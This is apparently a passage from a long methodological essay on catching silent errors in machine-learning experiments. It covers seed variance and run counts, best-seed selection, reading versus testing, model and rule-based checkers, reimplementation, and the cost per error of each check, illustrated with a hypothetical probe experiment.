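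In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time to measure how much each affected the scores. Resampling the data had the largest effect, and changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance.

If the researcher in the probe experiment fits the probe by logistic regression, a standard method with a single best solution, the initial weights and data order make no difference. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran logistic regression on 2,047 datasets and found no variation between seeds. With a fixed split, the probe would score exactly 91% under every seed, and the researcher would learn nothing about whether luck affected the score. To test for error F, the seed has to change the split.

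### How many runs are enough?

Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ of 2 points, so that about two-thirds of runs land within 2 points of the average. If a researcher runs two methods n times each and compares the averages, the typical gap due to chance is the standard error:

SE = σ√(2/n)

With one run per method, the standard error is 2.8 points, so a three-point gain is about what chance alone produces. Five runs per method reduce the standard error to 1.3 points.

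To plan an experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest gain worth detecting, Δ, and calculates the runs needed per method:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size Δ (the test's power). For a gain of 3 points and a spread of 2 points, n is about seven.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per method to detect 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
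|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 points | 63 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 points | 393 | 44 | 16 |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and that both methods have the same known spread. The spread is rarely known. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) estimates a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The smallest numbers in the table are therefore too low, since one run gives no estimate of the spread. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends Welch's t-test, which estimates each method's spread from the data. To detect a three-point gain, this test needs one or two more runs than the formula gives.

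Even a statistically significant difference can be due to chance. Colas and colleagues compared two "algorithms" with five seeds each and got a p-value of 0.031, although the two had the same true performance.

Running both methods with the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed can reduce noise. If one seed produces an easy test set, both methods benefit, and the advantage cancels out in the difference between their scores.

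### How much do scores vary in practice?

Changing the evaluation seed can move a model's score by several points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published reasoning models on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems on which one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Over ten seeds, the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

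Other groups had trained that model further with reinforcement learning and reported improvements. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but the best of its three models scored 31.3% in the retest, a gain of 2.6 points, which is smaller than the standard error of 2.9. DeepScaleR scored 37.0%, a gain of more than three standard errors, and was the only one of these models to improve robustly across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned to reason by training on another model's answers. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500.

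These seeds changed only how each finished model sampled its answers. They can't show whether the training would work a second time, because each group released a model from only one training run.

Larger test sets reduce the variation but don't remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent set-ups ten times on 500 software tasks, and the gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs per agent.

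Training seeds can matter just as much. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks comparing datasets and training recipes. They then trained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured and invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

Changing the seed can reverse an experiment's conclusion. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a self-improvement method based on majority voting gained 20 of 175 problems and lost 11 with one seed, but gained 19 and lost 29 on the same problems with another.

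Other experiments vary much less between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write code and found standard deviations below 0.5 points across three seeds. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained a smaller model, most standard deviations were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9. A researcher therefore can't assume that the spread in somebody else's experiment applies to their own.

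### Faults that repeated runs expose

A few short runs can test how the code handles its seed.

| Runs | What correct code should give | A possible fault if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The same seed twice | The same result, apart from rounding | One of the random generators has no seed |
| Two different seeds | Different results, if the program has a random step | The program ignores the seed or loads a saved result |
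| Ten repeats in a loop | Ten different results | The code resets the seed inside the loop |
| One run interrupted and resumed | The same result as an uninterrupted run | The program did not restore the generator's state |

A seed reset inside the training loop is harder to notice. If the code sets the same seed again before each pass through the data, the model sees the examples in the same order in every pass. Different seeds still give different orders, so the final scores vary normally between runs. Printing the first few examples of each pass would reveal the fault.

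Bouthillier and colleagues ran tests like these before measuring any variance. They ran each of five seeds five times for every source of randomness, and also interrupted runs after each pass through the data. They report that the tests "uncovered many bugs", but they give no count. This is encouraging but weak evidence that seed tests find faults in code.

Repeated runs can also show that training sometimes fails. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Most runs behaved alike, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and only those two had sudden jumps in their training loss. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), one of ten runs of a text classifier missed every positive example in one dataset.

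A run may fail because of a bug or an unstable training method, so someone has to look at its logs. Averaging it with the other runs would hide the problem. If one seed in five fails, there is a 51% chance that three runs all succeed and an 11% chance that ten do.

### Reporting only the best seed

Reporting only the best of several seeds can mislead readers. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above the average, and the best of ten about 3.1. Comparing the best of ten runs with the baseline's average would show a gain of about 3 points even if the two methods were identical.

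Roth measured this effect using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Choosing the best of ten seeds raised the AUC of random forests, a common type of classifier, by 0.016 on average, and choosing the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. In a separate experiment, the gain from ten seeds was 0.045, so its size is uncertain. The gain was smaller on larger datasets, and was 0.007 with 5,000 rows.

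Researchers can also select results without meaning to mislead, by adding seeds only until they like the result. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026) describes an experiment on layer order in a network. Two seeds showed the clear effect the researchers wanted, but it disappeared with four seeds and was still absent with eight. The researchers had a rule that any claim needed at least four seeds, and they set the threshold for a real difference before the final runs.

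Another safeguard is to choose the seeds in advance and publish every score. *MLToolBench* (2026) published every score and tested the final model from every run, without using test scores to choose a seed or checkpoint.

### A noise floor for comparing two implementations

The spread between seeds also shows how far two correct implementations may differ. Suppose the original probe scores 91% and a second team's version scores 86%, with one run each and a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. The standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so two correct versions would differ by at least five points about 8% of the time. The gap is suspicious but doesn't prove that either version has a bug. Tran and Dang compared two training stacks with only one seed, so they couldn't estimate this spread. When agents write the second version, the estimate should also include the variation between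 their attempts.

More runs make it easier to detect a difference between two versions of the code, but removing the randomness helps more. In *LODESTAR*, rerunning the same seed changed the score by 0.0010, while changing the seed gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.0054. Comparing two versions that make the same random choices can therefore reveal much smaller differences.

Two programs given the same seed may still draw different random numbers, so it is safer to save the random choices, such as the list of test statements, in a file that both programs read. Comparing their results then can't reveal a mistake in the split, because both programs use it.

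### Errors that every seed repeats

Averaging over seeds reduces random variation but doesn't correct an error that affects every run. Suppose the probe should score 86% and a bug adds five points to every run. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, the average of 100 runs will be about 91%, with a standard error of 0.2 points. Adding more runs would shrink the standard error but leave the average about five points too high.

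In Roth's results, logistic regression scored the same with every seed, but its scores still rose when the training data contained copies of test examples. Comparing seeds would have given no sign of this leak.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a similar problem in their Greek models. All 12 fine-tuned models they compared seemed to lose about three points on commonsense questions. When they asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The apparent loss came from the original format, which had produced the same false result for all 12 models.

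### Error F, and why A to E survive

To test for error F, the researcher draws ten new random splits, each with a new seed. For each split, the researcher scores the probe and the baseline on the same test statements and records the gap. Suppose the gaps average 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error of the average is then 0.6, and the 95% interval is 1.6 to 4.4. The original seven-point gap was a lucky draw, two standard deviations above the average.

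That interval is probably too narrow because the ten splits share many statements and so are not independent. Roth found that 95% intervals calculated in the usual way from overlapping training sets contained the right value only 55% of the time.

Errors A to E don't depend on the seed. Every run saves the wrong layer, counts the unverified statements as false, omits the chat template and ignores the regularisation setting. A new random split changes which near-duplicates leak, but some will leak under almost any seed. The average over ten seeds puts the probe three points ahead of the baseline. But if the template would add six points to the baseline, as in the earlier example, the baseline is really three points better than the probe.

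## Which check catches which error?

Most of the experiments so far measured one check at a time, each on its own collection of faults. A tool that caught 78% of one collection may be worse than a reviewer who caught 30% of another, because the second collection's faults may have been harder to catch. Trying several checks on the same faulty programs is fairer, but few researchers have done so, and some of the most informative studies are decades old.

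### Reading and testing the same programs

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) asked 32 professional programmers and 42 students to find the faults in four programs: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling routines and a bibliography database. The programs were between 145 and 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. The original programmers had made at least 19 of these during development.

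Every participant used three techniques, each on a different program. Code readers worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification, all without running the code. Functional testers chose inputs by reading the specification and compared the outputs with it, without ever seeing the code. Structural testers chose inputs that would run every statement in the code, and saw the specification only when judging the outputs.

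| Average number of faults found per program | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| 29 students (1982) | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students (1983) | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |

The professionals found the most faults by reading, even though they mainly used functional testing in their jobs and the code had no comments. Among the 1982 students, reading and functional testing did about equally well and structural testing did worse. Among the 1983 students, the differences between the techniques could be due to chance.

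The techniques also differed in the kinds of faults they found. Readers found about 47% of interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while functional testers found 31% and structural testers 25%. Functional testers found two-thirds of control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch, and readers found 43%. Error A, the wrong layer, can be an interface fault if the author misunderstood how the library numbers its layers.

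The testers' inputs made only 68% of the faults visible in the output, and the testers noticed only 70% of the visible ones. Their inputs ran 97% of the statements on average, but running more of the code did not correlate with finding more faults. For example, one routine could add more than the permitted five elements to a list, but a test that adds only two elements runs that routine and gets the right answer.

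The professionals were also overconfident, estimating that they had found 75% of the faults when they had found about 50%. Readers' estimates correlated with their actual results (0.79), but functional testers' estimates did not. A researcher's feeling that a pipeline is probably fine after testing it is therefore weak evidence.

Reading may have worked well partly because the programs were short enough for one person to keep in mind. The longest had 365 lines, and experiment code is often much longer.

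### How much do the checks overlap?

There is little reason to run two checks that find the same faults. In *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, Shimeall and Leveson (1991) compared which faults five techniques detected. The techniques were voting among several versions of a program, run-time assertions, testing, code reading, and static data-flow analysis. Run-time assertions are conditions that a program tests as it runs, such as that a probability lies between 0 and 1. In static data-flow analysis, a tool searches the code for mistakes such as using a variable before giving it a value.

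*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, applied the same five techniques to independently written versions of a program. Most of the faults were found by only one technique each. The thesis also concludes that voting is no substitute for testing, because voting among untested versions may not improve reliability enough.

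Voting and testing can complement each other, however. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 versions of one program with 61 distinct faults, seven of which appeared in similar form in more than one version. Comparing the versions' outputs could expose the other 54, given inputs that trigger them. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

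### Tracing numbers, rerunning code and reading

Two recent studies by Dong compare automatic checks with a model reader. One covers reported results and the other covers data.

For the study of results, Dong took 74 correct programs from SciCode and built a small research record for each, containing its inputs, a run log, a results file and a written report. Dong then made a faulty copy of each record. In 49 copies, the documents contradicted one another. In the other 25, the log, results file and report all gave the same wrong number, which was either 1,000 times too large or off by 5%.

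An automatic check traced every number in the report back to its source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent records and none of the 25 consistent ones, where every number matched its source. GPT-5.6 Terra read each record four times and flagged 23 of the 25 consistent ones, usually after working out the result from the code by hand. In one case it calculated a KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, as 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations, and the other 21 were sound.

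The model's performance on the 49 inconsistent records is weak evidence of how well it reads code, because its prompt included the tracing check's findings. Its success on the other 25 depended on the programs being small, since a model can calculate one divergence by hand but can't train a probe that way.

Dong also reran the programs and compared their output with the reports. This missed four faults because the comparison used the default tolerance of a standard function, np.allclose, which treats two numbers near zero as equal if they differ by less than about 10⁻⁸. If the correct answer is 10⁻¹² and the report gives 10⁻⁹, the report is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still passes.

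The model also flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean records. Dong read these flags and found that eight described real defects Dong had introduced by accident, such as a unit label that contradicted the code's documentation. This brought the false-alarm rate down from an apparent 16% to about 5%.

### Rules and readers on the same data

In the data study, Dong took 280 samples of 120 rows from four public tables of physical measurements, and planted a fault in half of the samples. The seven kinds of fault included mixed units, swapped columns and duplicated rows. Each sample came with a card that explained the columns and their units. Before creating any samples, Dong used the cards to write a validator, a program that tests data against fixed rules. GPT-5.6 Terra read each sample four times.

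| Which check flagged the faulty sample | Samples (of 140) |
|---|---|
| Both | 45 |
| Validator only | 47 |
| Model reader only | 20 |
| Neither | 28 |

The validator flagged 92 faulty samples, the reader flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The reader caught 42% of the faulty samples that the validator missed, close to the 49% it caught of those the validator flagged, so it was useful as a second check.

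The reader did best on faults that are hard to write a rule for. In one sample, Dong had converted an atomic radius from picometres to ångströms, which made it 1.6. The reader's explanation was that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. But it flagged none of the 20 samples with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled the outcome column. Finding such faults requires comparing many rows, which a short program does much better. A model that misses exact duplicates is also unlikely to catch error B, which requires matching two differently worded statements about Paris.

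Of the 140 clean samples, the validator flagged none, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged four, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, flagged 67. In at least 48 of those 67, Haiku's output contained a false statement about the file, such as a wrong row count.

### A difference of 217 to nil

Sometimes every automatic check passes and someone has to notice that the result looks strange. Jeff Otterson's *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* describes such a case in detail. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for a Python module, and a program then injected small bugs into the module to see which ones the tests missed. A critic model wrote more tests to catch the missed bugs. Otterson wanted to know whether GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, would be a better critic than Claude Sonnet 5 itself.

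The runs with the GPT critic caught 217 bugs that the runs with the Claude critic missed, and there were no bugs that only the Claude runs caught. If the two were equally good, each of the 217 would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a result this lopsided would be

p = 2 × (1/2)²¹⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶

Almost all of this difference came from the limit on reply length mentioned in the first section, which cut off Claude's longer replies at 16,000 tokens and did not apply to GPT's. The harness rejected the truncated replies, scored them zero, and recorded reasons that seemed unrelated to length.

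Otterson had built automatic checks for this kind of problem. One was a dry run without any model, and another was a known-answer test, which confirmed that the system counted a test certain to catch a bug. The checks had already exposed other silent errors, but these two didn't use real replies from a model, so they couldn't reach the limit. The error was found only after all the runs had finished, during a final review of the analysis that examined why these replies kept failing.

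After the repair, the difference was five bugs to none, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Some of that drop was due to missing data. Otterson left out the module that had supplied 185 of the original 217 bugs, because the Claude runs on it kept failing for another reason. The other 32 bugs had come from a second module, and the two critics did equally well on it when Otterson reran it with a higher limit.

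Another model then reviewed the manuscript and found a second flaw. The critics had started from different sets of tests, and the quality of those sets varied a lot. On one module, five attempts by the same model caught between 29 and 45 of 69 bugs. Otterson ran a new experiment with both critics starting from the same tests. The GPT critic caught 18 percentage points more of the remaining bugs on average, with a 95% interval from 4 to 35. More than half of the extra bugs came from a single run in which Claude produced a badly formatted reply and then hit the new limit of 32,000 tokens. The original conclusion may have been right about which critic caught more bugs, but the size of the difference was an artefact.

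More seeds would not have exposed the limit, because Claude's replies would have been long in most runs. A known-answer test with a 20,000-token reply would have exposed it. Someone comparing the two programs that called the models might also have noticed that only one set a limit.

### Six classes of error against six checks

The table below shows which checks can catch each class of error. Here, differential tests include metamorphic tests, and ablations include control runs. A dagger (†) means that at least one experiment measured how well the check caught errors of that class.

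| Class of error | Reading | Reimplementation | Differential test | Known-answer data | Ablation | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Sometimes†: finds obvious slips, few that survive tests | Likely†: two authors seldom make the same slip | Likely†: a correct reference gives other values | Sometimes†: only in stages the data passes through | Sometimes: exposes parts that do nothing | No, unless the slip is in handling seeds |
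| Setting never applied | Likely: nothing uses the parsed value | Likely: intermediate values differ | Likely: changing the setting has no effect | Sometimes: the answer may still be right | Likely: switching it off has no effect | No, unless the setting is the seed |
| Misreading | Sometimes†: reader needs the documentation | Sometimes†: second author may misread it too | No: both sides usually share the reading | Sometimes: if someone else builds the data | No: every run shares it | No: every run shares it |
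| Design fault | Sometimes†: some are visible only in the data | No: second author follows the same design | No: both sides follow the same design | Sometimes: null data may give false effects | Sometimes: a control may score too well | No: every run shares it |
| Library or environment | Sometimes: the fault is outside the code | Sometimes: if the second version uses other software | Likely†: another library gives other values | Sometimes†: finds faults inside a model, few around it | Sometimes: if it varies the affected part | No: every run uses the same software |
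| Chance result | Sometimes: reader sees the single seed, not its effect | Sometimes: new random draws, but looks like a bug | No: both sides use the same draws | Sometimes: null runs show how often luck wins | No: its own runs are just as noisy | Likely†: shows the spread |

Only ten of the 36 verdicts have a dagger, and the evidence for some of those is thin. Reading is rated "sometimes" for slips because models caught about 99% of planted bugs in Farrag's study but 10.7% of the defects that had survived tests in Dong's. Reimplementation is rated "sometimes" for misreadings mainly because of Rovai's trials, in which the models had already seen the defective code. Samsonau's tool found every case of one kind of leakage and none of another, which supports a "sometimes" but not a percentage.

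The other 26 verdicts rest on reasoning, in some cases supported by a well-documented example. For instance, null data exposed a design fault in brain-imaging software, but we can't tell from one case how often it would expose others. The whole row on settings that the program never applies also rests on reasoning, though the logic is simple. Nobody seems to have run all six checks on the same set of experiment pipelines, so the boundary between "likely" and "sometimes" is partly a matter of judgement.

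### The verdict on errors A to F

Error E, the regularisation setting that the program ignores, is the easiest to catch. Four of the six checks should find it.

Comparing the activations with those from another author's version or another library will probably expose error A, the wrong layer. But if both authors use the same library and misunderstand how it numbers its layers, both versions will save the same wrong layer.

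The best check for error D, the missing chat template, is a differential test on the exact text that the baseline model receives. Like Otterson's token limit, this error handicaps one side of a comparison. Comparing the baseline's score with any published scores for the same model can also help, because a much lower score than expected is a warning sign.

Only repeated runs with new splits can measure error F, the lucky seed, though a reader can object that there was only one run.

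None of the six checks reliably catches error B, the near-duplicates. Reimplementation, differential tests and extra seeds will all seem to confirm the inflated score. Shuffled labels and a random model can only hint at the leak. A better check is to search the data file for pairs of statements that share most of their words.

Catching error C depends on somebody looking up N in the dataset's documentation. A reader, a second author or a person building test data could do this.

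### What one kind of check misses

Reading code is least effective when the code looks normal and the fault shows only when it runs. Examples include errors D and F, rounding errors inside a library, and many of the mistakes that survive testing.

Running code is least likely to reveal a fault when nothing triggers it or when every run repeats it. In Basili and Selby's experiment, 32% of the faults never showed in the output when testers ran the programs on their inputs, but a reader could have found all of them in the code. Repeating the analysis of the health-monitoring patch's data would never have exposed the half-second pause in the device's code.

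Some errors can escape all six checks because they are in a source that every check relies on. Suppose the dataset's documentation wrongly says that N means "false". A careful reader will find that the code agrees with the documentation, a second author will repeat the error in the reimplementation, and anyone who builds test data will expect the wrong count. Ablations and new seeds will keep the same labels. Only someone who reads the statements marked N will notice the mistake.

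The code can also be correct while the conclusion is wrong. If most of the true statements are the more familiar ones, the probe may be detecting familiarity rather than truth. All six checks could pass, because the program does what its author intended. To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs new data, such as unfamiliar true statements and popular misconceptions.

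## What does each check cost?

Checking code takes people's hours, computing time and model usage, which companies charge for. Some checks also need a precise specification, and somebody has to investigate every alarm. Reading takes longer the more lines there are. New seeds, ablations and the full run of a reimplementation need more computing time the longer training takes, however short the program is. A check on a single batch takes about the same effort whatever the length of the program or the training run.

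The check that takes the fewest resources therefore depends on the experiment. A survey analysis may have tens of thousands of lines of code and finish in minutes, while a training script of a few hundred lines may run on a cluster for weeks.

### Reading

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs whose developers had recorded their own reviews and defects. Reviews at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in the code. Review speed made a difference even after the analysis accounted for the developers' ability.

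Many people read faster than that. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports about 630 lines an hour, counting blank lines and comments. In *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers at one organisation reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects. Their colleagues then read it at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68%. Part of that difference is probably because the colleagues hadn't written the code.

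AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews at Cisco. It recommends reading no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The company that sold Cisco its reviewing software did the analysis.

The average paper in the study by Kohler and colleagues has 5,599 lines of code. Reading them at 200 lines an hour takes 28 hours, or 19 sessions of 90 minutes, and costs $2,800 if a researcher's time costs $100 an hour. The shortest program, with 93 lines, would take half an hour, and the longest, with 34,984 lines, would take 175 hours.

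Many projects seem to skip the reading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 changes that agents proposed to popular repositories, although maintainers may have read some without commenting. Reviewing such code can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more review rounds than human-written code.

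A model's review is much cheaper. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Code Review*, the company's reviewing service costs an average of $15–25 per proposed change and takes about 20 minutes. Larger changes cost more, and a team that requests a review after every update pays each time. Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request* lists competitors that charge a subscription per user or bill by the amount of text processed.

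Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines. At $25 a review, that would be about $3 an issue, though reviews of large changes probably cost more. The Cisco reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, or about $7 a defect if a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour. Both figures include faults that would never change an experiment's result, so finding an error that silently changes a result costs far more.

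Anthropic also reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The false alarm rate is probably higher, because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Dong's model reader flagged about a fifth of the correct scientific programs in a single reading.

### Rewriting

In early 2025, independent reimplementation was slow for people and unreliable for agents. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well both could reproduce machine-learning papers without the original code. On three papers, machine-learning PhDs met 41.4% of the weighted grading criteria after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, and OpenAI's o1 met 26.6%. The best agent tested on all 20 papers met 21.0%.

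Agents a year later were much more useful, though on an easier task. In the first version of their study, Kohler and colleagues reported that their seven combinations of model and scaffold took 8 to 35 minutes per paper on average. The five whose costs they could measure averaged $0.93 to $7.54 per paper. The most accurate combination was also the slowest and most expensive. These agents had the original data and mostly ran regressions, so reimplementing an experiment that trains a large model would cost more.

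Paying for longer agent runs may help a little. Kohler and colleagues found that generating twice as much text was associated with a paper grade 0.17 steps higher. Among runs of the same agent, the difference was 0.10 steps and could easily have been chance.

Writing the specification can take far more work than writing the code. For each paper in PaperBench, Starace and colleagues spent several weeks drawing up grading criteria with one of the original authors, and they asked the authors to clarify anything the papers had left unclear. A specification for a reimplementation takes less work than that, but someone still has to decide what every step should do. Kohler and colleagues avoided this work by having a model extract the specification from each paper, but they spent some of the time they saved investigating mismatches caused by gaps in the papers.

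Comparing the results can take a lot of time or money too. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt, while a model did it for about $66. Judging only the code, without running it, cut the price to about $10, but for o1 the code-only scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the full scores.

Running a second version also takes computing time. Tran and Dang timed 500 updates of their medical fine-tuning on each of their two stacks. PyTorch took 4.6 seconds per update and numbat took 4.1, so the check roughly doubled the computing time. Their two full runs would have taken about 80 hours one after the other. These figures exclude the work of writing numbat, which a researcher who can use two existing frameworks avoids.

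The quickest parts of Tran and Dang's comparison were also among the most useful. Comparing the untrained model's loss in both stacks takes minutes, and they think it would have caught several of their faults. Comparing the tokens for a handful of records is the next quickest check, and it would have exposed the wrong chat template.

### Checks that take seconds

Gwardys's full set of one-batch checks took a median of 1.0 second and at most 10 seconds per model on 103 models. On a 91-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, the set took 6 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for one training step. Checking that the model can memorise a batch takes about half the time, and the researcher can skip it. Because the checks run this quickly, almost all the time they take up is time people spend on false alarms.

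### Cost per error found

To compare checks, a researcher can calculate what each one costs for every real error it finds:

cost per error = (cost of the check + false alarms × cost of resolving each) ÷ expected errors found

In the earlier example of 1,000 pipelines, 100 of them faulty, Gwardys's tool raised 78 true alarms and 54 false ones. Running it costs almost nothing. If each false alarm takes an hour to check, at $100 an hour, the cost per error found is 54 × $100 ÷ 78, or about $69.

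A model reader with the rates from Dong's study raised 73 true alarms and 324 false ones. The 1,000 reviews cost $20,000 at $20 each, and the false alarms cost $32,400 at $100 each, for a total of $718 per error found. If half of the pipelines were faulty, the cost per error would fall to $104 for the model reader and $8 for the other check. These figures can't be used to rank the two checks, because the bugs were different.

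The formula leaves out the effort of tracing and repairing real errors, which is usually smaller after a reading because the reader can name the faulty line. *Quality Is Free*, an analysis of data from programming courses, found that removing a defect during unit testing took several times as much effort as removing it earlier. A false alarm from a comparison of runs is also likely to take longer to dismiss than one from a reading, because the comparison doesn't identify a line to check.

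### A budget for the probe experiment

Suppose the probe experiment has 1,000 lines of code and contains all six errors, A to F. One full run costs either $10 or $100,000, as it might if the researchers had to train the language model themselves. The budget also needs these assumptions:

- A check has an 80% chance of finding an error if the table in the previous section rates it "likely", 30% if "sometimes" and 0% if "no".
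- A person's time costs $100 an hour. A false alarm takes one hour to resolve after a reading and three hours after any other check.
- A person reads 200 lines an hour and a model's review costs $20. Each finds the same share of errors and raises one false alarm.
- For the reimplementation, a person spends four hours on the specification and an agent writes the code for $8. The researcher compares the versions at five points, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm.
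- The known-answer test uses a small dataset, so its run costs 1% of a full one.
- The ablations take five runs: three with a component removed, one control and one unchanged repeat. The seed test takes nine extra runs.

| Check | Labour and model usage | Full runs | False alarms | Errors found | Cost per error, $10 runs | Cost per error, $100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reading | $20 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | $52 | $52 |
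| Differential tests | $200 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | $108 | $108 |
| Ablations | $100 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | $176 | $294,000 |
| Known-answer test | $300 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.8 | $183 | $739 |
| New seeds | $100 | 9 | 0 | 0.8 | $238 | $1,125,000 |
| Human reading | $500 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | $261 | $261 |
| Reimplementation | $408 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | $287 | $40,300 |

When a run costs $10, people's time is the main expense, and most of the checks cost about the same per error, so slightly different assumptions would reorder the bottom five. When a run costs $100,000, the differences are far too large for such small changes to affect the order. Human reading moves from sixth place to third, and ablations fall from third to sixth.

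The table assumes that each check is the only one, but a check adds little by finding an error that another has already found. If the researcher has already used a model reader and differential tests, and the checks miss errors independently, about 2.4 of the six errors remain on average, and error F, the lucky seed, remains 70% of the time. If each run costs $10, new seeds would then cost $339 for each further error found, compared with $455 for the known-answer test and $1,185 for a reimplementation. New seeds ranked fifth in the table, but they are the best third check because they find an error that the first two usually miss.

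These figures all underestimate the cost per error for ordinary code, which rarely contains six errors. If each error were present only one time in five, every cost per error would be five times as high, but the checks would rank in the same order.

### Shorter runs

Researchers can cut the cost of the expensive checks by using fewer updates, less data or a smaller model. If a shortened run costs $1,000 instead of $100,000, the reimplementation's cost per error found falls from about $40,300 to $683. Even if the short run caught only a tenth as many errors, finding each one would cost about $6,800.

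Some errors appear only after a little training. One of Tran and Dang's faults, an adapter in the wrong place, passed their unit tests and the comparison of untrained models. It showed up only in the loss during training. Comparing untrained models also can't reveal an evaluation that leaves out the adapter, because a new adapter normally has no effect. Tran and Dang's 500-update timing run was about 5% of the full length, and a comparison that long would have included two measurements of held-out loss.

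Other errors appear only at full scale. The BLOOM-176B bug, for example, could not appear on a single GPU, and the model trained with mismatched engines began to get worse only after step 280. Tran and Dang's own evidence comes from one small model trained in 32-bit precision on one device at a time, so we can learn little from it about the cost or the faults of large distributed runs.

Shrinking an experiment can also cause false alarms. Gwardys reduced many models to fit on a small GPU, and the reduced settings broke one of them. Another model divides images into patches 14 pixels wide. When images were cut to 64 pixels, the patches left an 8-pixel border uncovered, so the tool wrongly reported that the model was not using part of its input.

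Short runs are a poor substitute for a seed test, because the spread between seeds may differ in a longer run or a larger model. Repeating only the stages that change is often better. In the probe experiment, the researcher can save the activations once and refit the probe on ten different splits in minutes. The refits cost little even if training the language model cost $100,000.

The researcher can also compare the first few hundred updates of the real run with those of a second implementation. The researcher has to pay for the real run anyway, so this check adds only the cost of a short run of the second implementation. If the two disagree, the researcher can stop before spending the rest of the $100,000.

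### Which check to run first

The researcher should generally start with the cheapest check, partly because fixing an error in the code can make earlier results out of date. If someone runs nine new seeds and then discovers error E, the ignored regularisation setting, all nine runs will have used the wrong probe. Repeating them costs $90 in one case and $900,000 in the other.

The order below starts with one-batch checks because they cost almost nothing, although they can't find any of errors A to F, which are all outside the model. Each later check is the one that, according to the budget, has the lowest cost per error still undetected.

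| Order | If a run costs $10 | If a run costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-batch checks | One-batch checks |
| 2 | Model reading | Model reading |
| 3 | Differential tests | Differential tests |
| 4 | New seeds | Human reading |
| 5 | Known-answer test | Known-answer test |
| 6 | Ablations | Reimplementation |
| 7 | Human reading | Ablations |
| 8 | Reimplementation | New seeds |

Most people could not afford to run the last three checks in the right-hand column at full scale, so they would have to use short runs or repeat only the later stages.

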